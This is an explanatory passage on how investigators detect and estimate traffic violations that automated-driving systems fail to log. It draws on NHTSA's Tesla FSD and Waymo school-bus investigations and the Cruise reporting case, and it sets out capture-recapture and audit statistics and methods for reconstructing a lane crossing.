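NHTSA had 58 incidents when it opened PE25012, its investigation of traffic violations by cars using FSD, on 7 October 2025. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) attributes 44 of them to complaints and 14 to media reports and reports under the order. Only 14 of the 58 incidents involved a crash, and 10 of those crashes injured a total of 23 people. Of the 44 complaints, 41 described no crash. Those drivers did not have to write to NHTSA, and without their complaints the agency would have seen mostly crashes. By December the number of complaints had risen to 62.

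In many of the incidents, the car either entered an intersection against a red light or entered the opposing lanes, in some cases by crossing a double yellow line while going straight. Six company reports described red-light crashes, at least some of which happened after the car had come to a complete stop. Other cars went straight from a turn-only lane or turned from a through lane. Some drivers complained that FSD gave no warning of what it was about to do, and in some cases it apparently displayed the wrong signal colour.

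Several of the red-light incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA worked with the Maryland Transportation Authority and the state police, and concluded that the problem might be repeatable. A single complaint could be a driver's mistake, but the same error by different cars at the same lights suggests a cause specific to the location, such as the position of the signals or an error in the map. Sorting complaints by location can therefore expose a fault that no car has logged. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem at this intersection, but the fix may not extend to similar intersections elsewhere.

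In its December letter, NHTSA told Tesla to produce every complaint, field report, claim and lawsuit that might relate to these violations, and to describe its search methods in detail. What NHTSA receives depends on how well Tesla can find these records. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), dated 15 January, Tesla had searched for words that people would probably use to describe a traffic violation. The search also returned many unrelated records, so staff had to read each one. They had 8,313 left and could process about 300 a day, which is almost 28 days of work.

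Tesla expected to answer the detailed questions on each incident more slowly, at about 10 incidents a week. If 2 percent of the remaining records were relevant, there would be 166 incidents, which would take more than 16 weeks. Tesla also said it was answering two other large NHTSA requests at the same time and that the holidays had taken up about two weeks. These are reasonable grounds for an extension. Tesla's need to estimate how many records were relevant also suggests that its records had no label for red-light or wrong-way violations.

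Irrelevant search results take time to review, but relevant records that the search misses matter more for completeness. A search for "red" or "light" would miss a customer's report that the car "just took off at the junction". Tesla could estimate how many violations its search missed by reading a random sample of the records it left out. If there were 200,000 such records and five in a sample of 1,000 described a violation, the search would have missed about 1,000. This check would not find violations that neither the car nor the driver noticed, because there would be no record of them to sample.

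NHTSA extended most of the deadlines to 23 February. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), dated 4 March, further extended the deadline for Tesla's answers about tests and software changes to 13 April. By agreement, those answers cover only FSD (Supervised), although the investigation also includes the earlier FSD (Beta). The investigation was still open later in April, when Electrek described it as one of three concurrent federal investigations into FSD.

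### When the company has the evidence

A report can also be incomplete because the company leaves out something it knows. On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. It then pulled towards the side of the road with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

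Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to study the crash, found that the software had wrongly classified it as a side impact. That error led the car to pull over when it should have stayed where it was. As with the misplaced lane, the car acted on a wrong description of its situation. But the car had also saved video of the dragging, and Cruise's first report to NHTSA did not mention the dragging even though employees already knew about it.

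In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for failing to report the crash fully. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report. Under the current order, the maximum penalty is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

A report may omit the most important event because the company did not detect it or because the company withheld it, and a reader outside the company may be unable to tell which. The two cases need different remedies, because penalties can deter a company from hiding a video but cannot make it report a lane crossing it has no record of. An investigator can tell the cases apart by finding out what the company had on the day it filed, including when the car uploaded its data, who opened the video and what they wrote about it. In the Tesla audit, NHTSA has asked about delays and completeness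 but has not alleged that Tesla concealed crashes.

### What the public cannot see

NHTSA receives the full version of a report before anything is redacted. It lets companies claim confidentiality for three fields: the version of the automation, whether the car was within the conditions its system was designed for, and the narrative of the crash. Before publishing a report, the agency also removes the day from each date and the last six characters of the vehicle identification number.

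A crash in Vineland, New Jersey, shows how much this can hide. On the morning of 22 August 2026, a Tesla travelling south on Route 55 ran off the left side of the road, crossed the grass median and hit a tree. It then entered the northbound lanes and hit a Chevrolet SUV head-on, killing the SUV's 68-year-old driver, Phillip Eastman. The state police reported that the Tesla's driver had lost control, and no news report mentioned driver assistance. In *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, Lambert (2026) matched the crash to a redacted report that Tesla had filed with NHTSA. The report describes a 2021 Model Y and lists its automation status as "Verified Engaged".

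That status does not prove that the software steered the car off the road. Under the order's definition, the system could have been on 25 seconds before the crash and off when the car left its lane. The driver might also have overridden the steering by accident, as in the Autopilot crashes described above. The police account does not rule out a software error either, since a car that leaves its lane under automation can look to a witness as if its driver lost control. The narrative might show what happened, but the public cannot read it. The vehicle's logs and video would be better evidence than the narrative.

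Lambert's article is part of a larger Electrek project, *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, which matches Tesla's redacted reports one by one with fatal crashes that news outlets had covered as ordinary accidents. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) covered further matches. The method works best for deaths, because local newspapers report them. An injury crash that no newspaper covered would be much harder to match.

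Redaction can also leave errors uncorrected. In one fatal crash that Electrek examined, Tesla reported a pre-crash speed of 4 mph, although the Tesla's airbags deployed. The figure might be a mistake or a reading from the wrong moment. Readers could probably tell which from the narrative, but it is redacted in the public version.

Companies have legitimate secrets, and a redacted narrative does not imply that the car was at fault. For some time, Tesla was the only operator of automated driving systems to redact every narrative in full. It later released the narratives of all 17 of its Robotaxi crashes, and Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* concludes that the automated system was not to blame for most of them. In those cases, redaction had hidden information that favoured Tesla. The consumer group Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to keep collecting the data,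 but its *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* objects that the order allows companies to redact potentially critical details.

### Questions to put to a manufacturer

NHTSA's audit letter is a good model for questioning any manufacturer, but it starts from crashes Tesla had already reported. The questions below also cover events that were never reported.

1. Which conditions make the car write a log entry or save video, and which of these rely on the perception software's own output? The answer should include known kinds of failure that no trigger covers.
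2. Which records does the car send, how soon does it send them, and how long does it keep the rest? An investigator may have only days to secure data that exist nowhere else.
3. How many cars failed to connect in each month, and which communication modules have had faults?
4. When did the telematics or database systems fail, and which reports did each failure delay or prevent?
5. Who or what labels a record with the system that was driving, and how many records have the label "unknown"?
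6. Which databases did staff search, with which terms and for which dates? They should also read a random sample of the records that the search did not return.
7. What happens to a complaint that the car's data do not support? The manufacturer should count these complaints separately and keep the video for each.
8. How many crashes did the company learn of from telematics, and how many from customers, lawsuits, the police and the news? If almost all came from telematics, it has probably missed many of the less severe ones.
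9. For each report, when did the crash happen, when did any employee first hear of it, and when did the company file?
10. How long before a crash can the system have switched off and still count as engaged?
11. Which incidents did staff consider and decide not to report, and for what reason?
12. Which details has the company redacted, and will it show them to an independent reviewer?
13. Which incidents on a list compiled from police reports and drivers' complaints can the company find in its own records? The investigator should give the company only dates, times and places, and keep back the description of what the car did. If the company has a record of the drive but nothing unusual in it, the next step is to obtain the video.

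## Finding unlogged events from outside evidence and estimating how many were missed

To check a manufacturer's records, an investigator needs a list of incidents that someone else compiled. No single source covers every incident, because a bus camera films only cars that pass the bus, insurers hear only about damage, and drivers complain only about errors they noticed. But an investigator can use the overlap between two incomplete lists to estimate how many events are on neither.

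### What each source can show

| Source | What it can show | Main bias | Delay | How a regulator gets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner complaints | Drifts, near misses and wrong turns without a crash | Only errors that someone noticed and bothered to report | Days to months | Directly from owners, or from the manufacturer |
| Police reports and citations | Injury crashes, and violations that an officer or camera caught | Few minor events, and often no mention of automation | Days to weeks | Police and state crash databases |
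| Fixed traffic cameras | Every vehicle that passes one place | Only the chosen sites, and poor images in some light | Footage may last only days | Prompt request to the road authority |
| Bus cameras | Vehicles that pass a stopped bus | Only bus routes at bus times | Days to months, until someone reviews the footage | School district or its camera contractor |
| Dashcams and other vehicles' sensors | The car's path as seen from nearby | Depends on who was there and still has the recording | Days, or never | Volunteers, legal demand, other manufacturers |
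| Insurance claims | Damage and injury, even if no police came | Nothing without a loss, and few small losses | Weeks to years | Insurers, or the manufacturer for claims against it |
| Passenger and social media video | The road, steering wheel and display together | Startling events, and places with many such cars | Hours to months | Public posts, then the original file from its owner |

Complaints supplied most of the incidents in NHTSA's investigation of traffic violations by Teslas. But low sun that hides a centre line from the car's camera may also hide it from the driver, who would then be less likely to notice a violation and report it. Complaints could therefore be scarcest in the conditions where the log is least reliable.

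A fixed camera is better for measuring lane position, because investigators can survey the road markings once and compare every passing car with them. If it faces a different direction from the traffic, it may also have a clear view at sunset when the car's camera does not. But its footage can't show whether a person or the software was steering. For a privately owned car, investigators have to give the manufacturer the time, place and number plate and ask whether the driver assistance system was on. A driverless taxi is easier to attribute because the company operates it and nobody is in the driver's seat.

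Insurance claims and most police crash reports start with damage or injury. They can reveal crashes that telematics missed, but they usually won't include a car that drifts over the lane line and returns without hitting anything.

A passenger's video sometimes shows the car's display, which makes it unusually good evidence of what the software perceived. But people mostly post startling clips, so the number of clips is a poor measure of how often an error happens. Investigators should ask for the original file, since a reposted copy may have lost its date or first few seconds, and check the video against another record in case someone has edited or fabricated it.

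NHTSA can get some of this material through the manufacturer. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA told Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, to count the complaints, field reports, damage claims, lawsuits and citations it knew of that involved its cars and stopped school buses, and to explain how it first learned of each incident. For incidents without a reportable crash, NHTSA wanted video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation to at least 30 seconds after it. These requests cover only incidents that Waymo knows about. In Austin, Texas, much of the evidence was recorded by the school buses' own cameras.

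### Waymo and Austin's school buses

On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo car came out of a side street beside a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near students getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report. Its opening document lists no complaints and no manufacturer reports. Since Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

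Austin's school district installed cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, Ekbatani (2026) reports in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The cameras were meant to catch any driver who passed illegally, and after the Atlanta incident the district searched the footage for Waymo's cars. Travis Pickford, the assistant chief of the district's police, says in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that bus drivers had not reported any of the violations.

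The district found 19 violations between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. That is about 1.5 a week. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in one of them, a car stopped briefly and then set off while a student was crossing the street.

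The drivers may have had little reason to single these cars out. Ekbatani puts illegal passes by all vehicles at a little over 7,000 a year, or about 40 per school day.

The cameras recorded each violation as it happened, so the delay came afterwards. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that they had captured 12 by October. On 29 October the district's lawyer wrote to Waymo, requesting $2,100 in unpaid fines and immediate action. A further letter on 20 November, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), put the total at 19. The district wanted Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. On 24 November, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it had done so in an e-mail from NHTSA, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*. Waymo disagreed with the district's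 assessment of the risk and declined the request.

### Why the cars drove on

Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted on 10 December. Its cars have features that keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August and deployed broadly in mid-September changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After this change, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as obstructing it, and the car could move off while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

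The bus violations were therefore at least partly errors of judgement, unlike the misplaced lane, which was purely a failure of detection. In the events that the recall describes, the car slowed or stopped for the bus and then wrongly proceeded. A trigger that compared the car's movement with the state of the stop arm could have caught many of these violations if the software had perceived the arm correctly, but one that relied on the software's assessment that it was right to proceed would have recorded none of them.

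The first event that Waymo attributes to this behaviour occurred on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and went on before the stop arm had folded back. Waymo's own field monitoring found the event, for which nobody issued a citation. In October, Waymo's engineers identified the cause while analysing an increase in such events. The recall report does not give the number of events they found, but it mentions 12 citations linked to the behaviour, dated from 25 September to 14 November. At least seven of Austin's 19 violations are therefore not among them. Some of those seven may have had a different cause or may not have led to a citation.

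The December recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, was for a fix that Waymo had installed between 5 and 17 November. The district complained that five violations occurred after Waymo said on 5 November that the updates were in place. But all 19 violations occurred on or before 14 November, and Waymo was still updating its fleet until 17 November, so the cars in those five may not yet have had the new software.

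That explanation cannot apply to violations after 17 November. In early December, the district provided a parking lot and seven buses for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. Ekbatani quotes a district official as saying that two or three more violations followed, and by mid-January the total had reached 24.

One of them happened at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in clear weather. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account based partly on video, describes an empty Waymo car that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on the other side of the road. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The car sent a remote assistance worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle passed, the worker answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the bus's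 stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind did the same.

The car had stopped as it should, but a person answered its remote-assistance request incorrectly. Its log could record the stop, the request and an answer that allowed it to proceed, which might look like routine remote assistance. Only a comparison with the video would show that the answer was wrong. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the finding in its headline, because the NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reports that the NTSB later added an incident from 25 March to its investigation.

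On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the recall had fixed the problem. NHTSA says that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. The violations continued, but the fix may still have made them less frequent. Waymo had deployed the faulty release broadly for only about two months before the fix, whereas almost a year passed between the fix and the query, and by then many more people were looking for violations. Comparing the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus before and after the fix would be fairer. NHTSA has asked Waymo how many such encounters each car has had.

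The public can't calculate that rate because NHTSA has kept both the total number of incidents and the number from the manufacturer confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post about the filing, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

### Waymo's defence

Waymo stresses that none of the incidents involved a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, is confident that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, Peña also says that Waymo has 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. This figure is relevant to overall risk, but it does not measure how often the cars obey a stop arm.

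The district's figures allow a rough comparison with other drivers. Over half a school year there would be about 3,500 illegal passes, and Waymo's 24 are about 0.7 percent of them. If Waymo's cars also accounted for 0.7 percent of all encounters with stopped buses, they performed about as well as the average vehicle. If their share of encounters was 2 percent, they passed illegally at about a third of the average rate, and if it was 0.2 percent, at more than three times the average rate. Peña's claim may be correct, but testing it requires knowing Waymo's share of encounters.

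Waymo most recently said that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but a citation requires someone to find the violation on video and act on it, and few school buses run in the summer. Waymo also says it has worked with the district to collect data on the buses' light patterns, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. This suggests that the cars may have had trouble recognising active signals, in addition to the misjudgement that the recall describes.

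NHTSA would have learned of a collision more directly, through the Standing General Order. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, Waymo reported the child's minor injuries to the agency.

### Estimating the events on neither list

Austin's cameras let the district count the violations it found, but not those it missed. Capture-recapture estimates the missing number from two lists. Biologists use it to count animals such as fish. They catch and mark some, release them, and later catch another batch. If 30 percent of the marked fish turn up in the second catch, that catch probably contains about 30 percent of all the fish in the lake.

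For lane crossings, the event log can serve as one catch and roadside cameras as the other. Suppose that in one month, on the same roads, the log contains 40 crossings and the cameras record 60, with 12 crossings on both lists. The cameras therefore found 12 of the 40 logged crossings, or 30 percent. If they found 30 percent of all crossings, then the total is 60 / 0.3 = 200. The general formula is

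N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 40 × 60 / 12 = 200

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of events on both.

| | On camera | Not on camera | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Not logged | 48 | 112 | 160 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

The two lists together contain 88 different crossings (40 + 60 − 12), which leaves an estimated 112 that are on neither list. The log contains a fifth of the estimated total.

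With so few matches, the estimate is very uncertain. A common correction for small samples adds 1 to each count and subtracts 1 from the result, which gives 41 × 61 / 13 − 1, or about 191. The usual approximate 95 percent interval is about 117 to 265. A regulator could conclude that the log is missing many crossings, but should not report 200 as an exact count.

Matching errors also have a large effect. If a camera's clock is wrong and staff miss two of the 12 matches, the estimate rises to 240. If they instead wrongly match three extra pairs, it falls to 160. Staff should decide in advance how close two records must be in time and place to count as the same event. They also need to remove duplicates from each list. In its letter to Waymo, NHTSA asks for multiple reports of one incident to be counted separately, which is sensible for an inventory of documents but would distort this calculation.

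The lists must also cover the same roads, dates and kinds of event. If the log covers a whole city and the cameras cover ten junctions, the calculation should use only log entries from those junctions. The estimate then applies only to those junctions, and the share of events missed may be higher or lower elsewhere in the city.

Road safety researchers have used capture-recapture to test police statistics. *Estimating deaths and injuries due to road traffic accidents in Karachi, Pakistan, through the capture-recapture method* (Razzak and Luby, 1998) compared police records with an ambulance service's logs and estimated that the police had recorded 56 percent of road deaths but only 4 percent of serious injuries. A regulator who assumed the police recorded injuries as completely as deaths would have badly underestimated the number of serious injuries.

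### When the log cannot record some events

The method can give a correct estimate even when some failures have no chance of entering the log, however long it runs. Suppose there are 200 crossings, and in 100 of them the software has misplaced the lane, so the log cannot record them. The log records 40 of the other 100. The cameras catch 30 percent of each group, or 60 crossings in total. Those 60 include 30 percent of the 40 logged crossings, so 12 are on both lists. The counts are again 40, 60 and 12, and the estimate is 200, which is correct.

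This works because the logged crossings are needed only to measure the cameras' detection rate. If the cameras are equally likely to catch crossings that the log can't record, that rate applies to all 200.

The estimate is too low if the cameras are worse at catching the unloggable half. Low sun could cause this by hiding the centre line from the roadside cameras as well as from the car. If the cameras catch only 10 percent of the unloggable crossings, they record 30 + 10 = 40 crossings in all. The overlap is still 12, so the estimate falls to 40 × 40 / 12 ≈ 133, although the true number is 200.

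| Share of unloggable crossings on camera | Logged | On camera | On both | Estimate | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 90 | 12 | 300 | 200 |
| 30% | 40 | 60 | 12 | 200 | 200 |
| 10% | 40 | 40 | 12 | 133 | 200 |
| 0% | 40 | 30 | 12 | 100 | 200 |

In general, if the log and the cameras are independent for the loggable crossings, the estimate equals

loggable crossings + unloggable crossings × (camera rate for unloggable / camera rate for loggable)

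With rates of 10 and 30 percent, only a third of the unloggable crossings enter the estimate. The investigator could not detect this shortfall from the counts of 40, 40 and 12. The best protection is an outside source that is unlikely to fail in the same conditions as the car, such as a camera with the sun behind it. The investigator can also stage crossings on a closed road with a human driver and measure how many the cameras catch in low sun and in ordinary light.

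Separate totals for low sun and ordinary light may not help if the log is one of the two lists. If the log has no entries from the low-sun period, both n₁ and m are zero, and the formula gives no answer. The investigator then needs two outside sources for that period, such as cameras and complaints.

Outside sources can also depend on each other. Dramatic events are more likely both to appear in a video and to lead to a complaint. Suppose each source independently catches 60 percent of 100 severe crossings and 10 percent of 100 mild ones. Each list has 70 events, and on average 37 are on both (36 severe and one mild). The combined estimate is 70 × 70 / 37, or about 132, well below the true 200. Estimating the two groups separately gives the correct totals of 60 × 60 / 36 = 100 severe and 10 × 10 / 1 = 100 mild crossings, although in practice an estimate based on a single match would be very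 unreliable.

Austin shows a more extreme form of dependence, because the district uses its bus videos to issue citations. Suppose all 12 citations in Waymo's recall report came from the district's 19 videos. Using the citations as the other list would give an estimate of 12 × 19 / 12 = 19 violations, which would suggest that the cameras had missed none. That result would be meaningless, since a violation had to be on video to produce a citation. Waymo's field monitoring would be a better list to compare with the videos. NHTSA could make that comparison if Waymo's answers include the date and place of each event and how the company learned of it.

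With a third source, the investigator can estimate the total from each pair of lists and compare the three results. If they differ by more than chance would explain, at least one pair is probably dependent or covers a different kind of event. Similar totals are less conclusive because glare, for example, could affect all three sources. If the sources tend to catch the same obvious events, the estimate will be too low, so it may be best to treat it as a rough minimum.

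### Auditing drives with no log entry

A random audit can find missed events without matching them to log entries. The auditor randomly selects minutes of driving that have no log entry, watches the video and checks whether the car stayed in its lane. The auditor, not the manufacturer, should make the selection, using a list of all drives. If the manufacturer supplied only drives that its cars had uploaded, drives with a broken connection could never be selected.

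Suppose the auditor checks 2,000 minutes and finds four crossings. That is a rate of 0.2 percent, so a million unlogged minutes would contain about 2,000 crossings. With only four events, the 95 percent interval is wide, from about 550 to 5,100.

If the auditor finds no crossings, the rate may still be above zero. The rule of three puts the 95 percent upper bound on the rate at about 3/n when n independent samples contain no events. To derive this, suppose a fraction p of minutes contain a crossing. The chance that n random minutes contain none is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

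A clean audit of 1,000 minutes is therefore consistent with a rate of up to 0.3 percent, or 3,000 crossings in a million minutes of driving. To lower that limit to 100 crossings, the auditor would need 30,000 clean minutes, or 500 hours of video.

An audit can also find no missed events even when the capture-recapture estimate is high. In the example above, 160 of the 200 crossings were not in the log. If they were spread over 100,000 unlogged minutes, a random sample of 1,000 minutes would contain 1.6 of them on average and would have about a 20 percent chance of containing none.

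The rule holds only if reviewers notice every crossing in the sample. An auditor can test this by mixing in videos of known crossings without telling the reviewers which they are. If they find 80 percent, the limit becomes 3 / (0.8 × 1,000), or 0.375 percent. The auditor should put videos in which glare hides the line in a separate group, because counting them as clean would repeat the car's error. Sampling one minute from each of 1,000 drives is also better than sampling 1,000 minutes from a few long drives, because neighbouring minutes share the same road and light.

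The auditor can get more from the same hours by sampling low sun, wet nights and worn markings more heavily. Suppose low sun makes up 5 percent of a million unlogged minutes. If a sample of 1,000 low-sun minutes contains ten crossings, the estimate for all 50,000 is 500. If a sample of 1,000 minutes from the other 950,000 contains none, the upper limit for ordinary driving is about 2,850. The sample reveals a problem in low sun, but most of the remaining uncertainty is in ordinary driving because it makes up 95 percent of the minutes.

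All of this requires video from times when the car logged nothing unusual. Cars with openpilot save such video, but if a car saves video only around a trigger, the auditor has to arrange random recording in advance or fit a separate camera to some of the cars.

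## Reconstructing a lane crossing that the vehicle did not log

Once a complaint or an audit has identified a minute of driving, an investigator has to work out where the car was, where the line was and where the software estimated the lane to be. Suppose a driver complains that the car drifted over the centre line on a bend at sunset and came back. It happened on 20 March, at latitude 40 degrees north, on a two-lane road with 3.6 m lanes that bends right with a radius of 500 m. The car is 1.9 m wide and was heading roughly west at 25 m/s (56 mph) with a driver assistance system switched on.

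If the car is travelling at 25 m/s and points 1 degree to the left of the lane's direction, it moves sideways at 25 × sin 1°, or about 0.44 m/s. From the middle of the lane, it covers the 0.85 m margin to the line in about two seconds. After another 0.8 seconds, its centre is 1.2 m from the lane's centre and its left side is 0.35 m over the line. The driver then steers back at twice that sideways speed, and the car is inside the line again 0.4 seconds later. The crossing lasts 1.2 seconds and covers 30 m of road. The investigator begins with only the driver's memory of it.

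### Save the data first

A car that keeps only recent video overwrites it while driving, so the owner should park the car. The owner should also refuse software updates and ask workshops not to clear fault codes. The manufacturer may hold the only copy of the video, so the owner should write to it the same day, giving the vehicle identification number and a generous time window, and request any roadside footage that day too. *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla had the video of a crash in Batavia in which a Model Y turning left killed a teacher.

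The investigator should ask for every kind of record, including those that seem redundant. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes of Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, Ford's driver assistance system. In the San Antonio crash, the module that should have saved forward images and sensor detections recorded nothing, possibly because it lost power, but the airbag module and the driver-facing camera's module saved their data. One telematics program stopped about five and a half minutes before the crash, and another sent its last sample six seconds before it.

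Ford learned of that crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an online forum, so anyone writing a preservation letter should not assume that the manufacturer already knows about a crash. Outsiders may also be unable to read the data they preserve, since Ford had to decrypt the data from the driver-camera module with a tool that is not on sale.

A drift without an impact is harder to reconstruct. The driver-camera module saves data only when the airbag module activates, the driver slows suddenly or the car brakes itself in an emergency. None of those happened on the sunset bend. In a car like this Ford, the best surviving record might be telematics data recorded once a second, and only if Ford had approved the road for hands-free driving.

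Investigators often open and re-save the only video file, which can strip its timestamps. They should work on a copy and keep the original with a record of everyone who has handled it.

### Fix the time and place

In its investigation of traffic violations by Teslas, NHTSA asks for the date, local time, latitude and longitude of each incident, along with the versions of the car's software, driving system and map data. The versions matter because a later update may place the lane differently on the same road.

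Cars, phones and roadside cameras have separate clocks, some set to universal time and others to local time. If the clocks of the video and the steering record differ by half a second, the investigator will pair each picture with a position 12.5 m further along the road. During the drift, the position will also be wrong by 0.22 m sideways, which is most of the 0.35 m overlap. In a crash, the impact appears in every record, so investigators can use it to align them. Here the best substitute is the driver's correction, which appears as a jump in the steering angle and a sudden turn in the video.

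### Rebuild the path

An investigator can draw the car's path over a short distance from speed and yaw rate alone. For each time step, the investigator multiplies the yaw rate by the length of the step and adds the result to the heading, then moves the car's plotted position in the new direction by its speed multiplied by the length of the step. Steering angle provides a check, though on a sloping road or with uneven tyres a car can travel straight with the wheel slightly turned.

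A car that follows this bend turns at 25/500 radians per second, or 2.9 degrees per second. The drift departs from that turn by 1 degree, so the investigator can tell little from the path until they lay it over an accurate plan of the road.

Small sensor errors also cause position errors that grow quickly. If the yaw-rate sensor has a constant error b, in radians per second, the sideways error after t seconds is ½vbt², where v is the car's speed. At 25 m/s, an error of 0.1 degrees per second gives a sideways error of 0.20 m after three seconds and 2.2 m after ten. The investigator can estimate b from the sensor's reading while the car was standing still, when its true yaw rate was zero. Even with this correction, the method is good for tracking a car for a few seconds from a known position but poor at finding that starting position.

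Satellite positioning does not drift, but it is too coarse to show whether a car was 0.35 m over the line. It can identify the bend and roughly where on it the car was. Suppose GPS puts the car 0.35 m over the line, with a standard deviation of 2 m, which is at the better end of the range for standard commercial GPS. If the error is equally likely to fall on either side, the chance that the car was really over the line is about 57 percent. Averaging ten readings from the same few seconds barely helps, because they share most of their error.

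### Survey the road before it changes

Investigators should survey the road promptly, because crews may repaint a worn line within weeks, sometimes in response to the incident. The survey should start 750 m before the crossing, the distance the car covered in the preceding 30 seconds. It should record both edges of each painted line, both edges of the pavement, and fixed features visible to a car's camera, such as signposts, drain covers and cracks. Photographs should show how worn the paint is. If crews have already repainted the line, dated aerial or street-level images may show the old one.

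The surveyor also has to decide what counts as crossing. In this case, the 0.35 m runs from the side of the car's body to the middle of the centre line. If the line is 10 cm wide, the overlap past its far edge is 0.30 m. Measuring from the mirrors instead of the body would increase the overlap, and measuring from the tyres, which sit slightly inside the body, would reduce it. If a 4.7 m car points 1 degree to the left, its front corner is also 8 cm further over than its rear corner. Any of these choices is defensible if the investigator makes it before measuring and applies it throughout.

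### Work out the sun and the weather

The sun's elevation h follows from the latitude φ, the sun's declination δ (its angle north or south of the equator) and the hour angle H, which is 15 degrees for each hour since solar noon:

sin h = sin φ sin δ + cos φ cos δ cos H

On 20 March, δ is close to zero. If the drift happened 5 hours and 20 minutes after solar noon, H is 80 degrees and sin h = 0.766 × 0.174, so the sun was 7.6 degrees above the horizon. A similar formula, or an online almanac, gives its compass bearing as about 263.5 degrees, slightly south of west. If the car was on a bearing of 262 degrees when the drift began, the sun was almost straight ahead. By the time the driver steered back, the bend had turned the car to 270 degrees and the sun was about 6 degrees to the left.

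An error of one minute hardly changes this result, but a mistake over daylight saving time would put the sun either below the horizon or 19 degrees above it. The formula also does not account for obstructions. A tree 10 m tall and 60 m from the car would have hidden the sun completely. The investigator should therefore go to the bend at the same time of day within a few days and film through the windshield of a similar car.

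Weather stations can miss a local shower, so the video is a better guide to whether the road was wet. It shows wipers, spray and reflections.

### Measure the overlap from video

Investigators already measure motion from vehicle camera footage. For the fatal crash described in *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, the NTSB used the Tesla's forward video to estimate that the truck had been travelling at 11 mph.

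To measure a position, the investigator corrects for lens distortion, then identifies at least four surveyed points on the road surface in one frame. On a flat road, these points determine how pixels convert to metres. Suppose that with this camera, one pixel covers 1 cm from side to side at a distance of 10 m. When the drift is at its widest, the centre line is 0.60 m to the left of the car's centre and the side of the car is 0.95 m to the left, which gives the 0.35 m overlap.

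In the image, the line appears closer than 0.60 m. At 10 m ahead, the car's 1-degree angle shifts the line 0.17 m toward the middle of the image, and the bend shifts it another 0.10 m, leaving it 0.33 m, or 33 pixels, from the middle. An investigator who took 0.33 m as the distance beside the car would report an overlap of 0.62 m instead of 0.35 m. To avoid this error, the investigator can use the surveyed shape of the road to trace the line back to the car.

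The survey also helps when glare hides the line. If the right-hand pavement edge and two signposts are still visible, the investigator can use them to locate the car and take the line's position from the survey. This is the main reason to survey objects other than the line. If glare hides everything, the investigator can measure the car's position in the last clear frame before the glare and the first clear frame after it, then use speed and yaw rate to estimate its path between them.

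Even low-quality images may be enough to show whether the vehicle crossed a lane line. The Ford in the second BlueCruise crash, in Philadelphia, saved one 120-by-160-pixel image per second. If such an image is 160 pixels wide and covers 50 degrees horizontally, each pixel spans about 6 cm at a distance of 10 m. A crossing that lasts 1.2 seconds would appear in one or two images.

### Compare the software's lane with the real one

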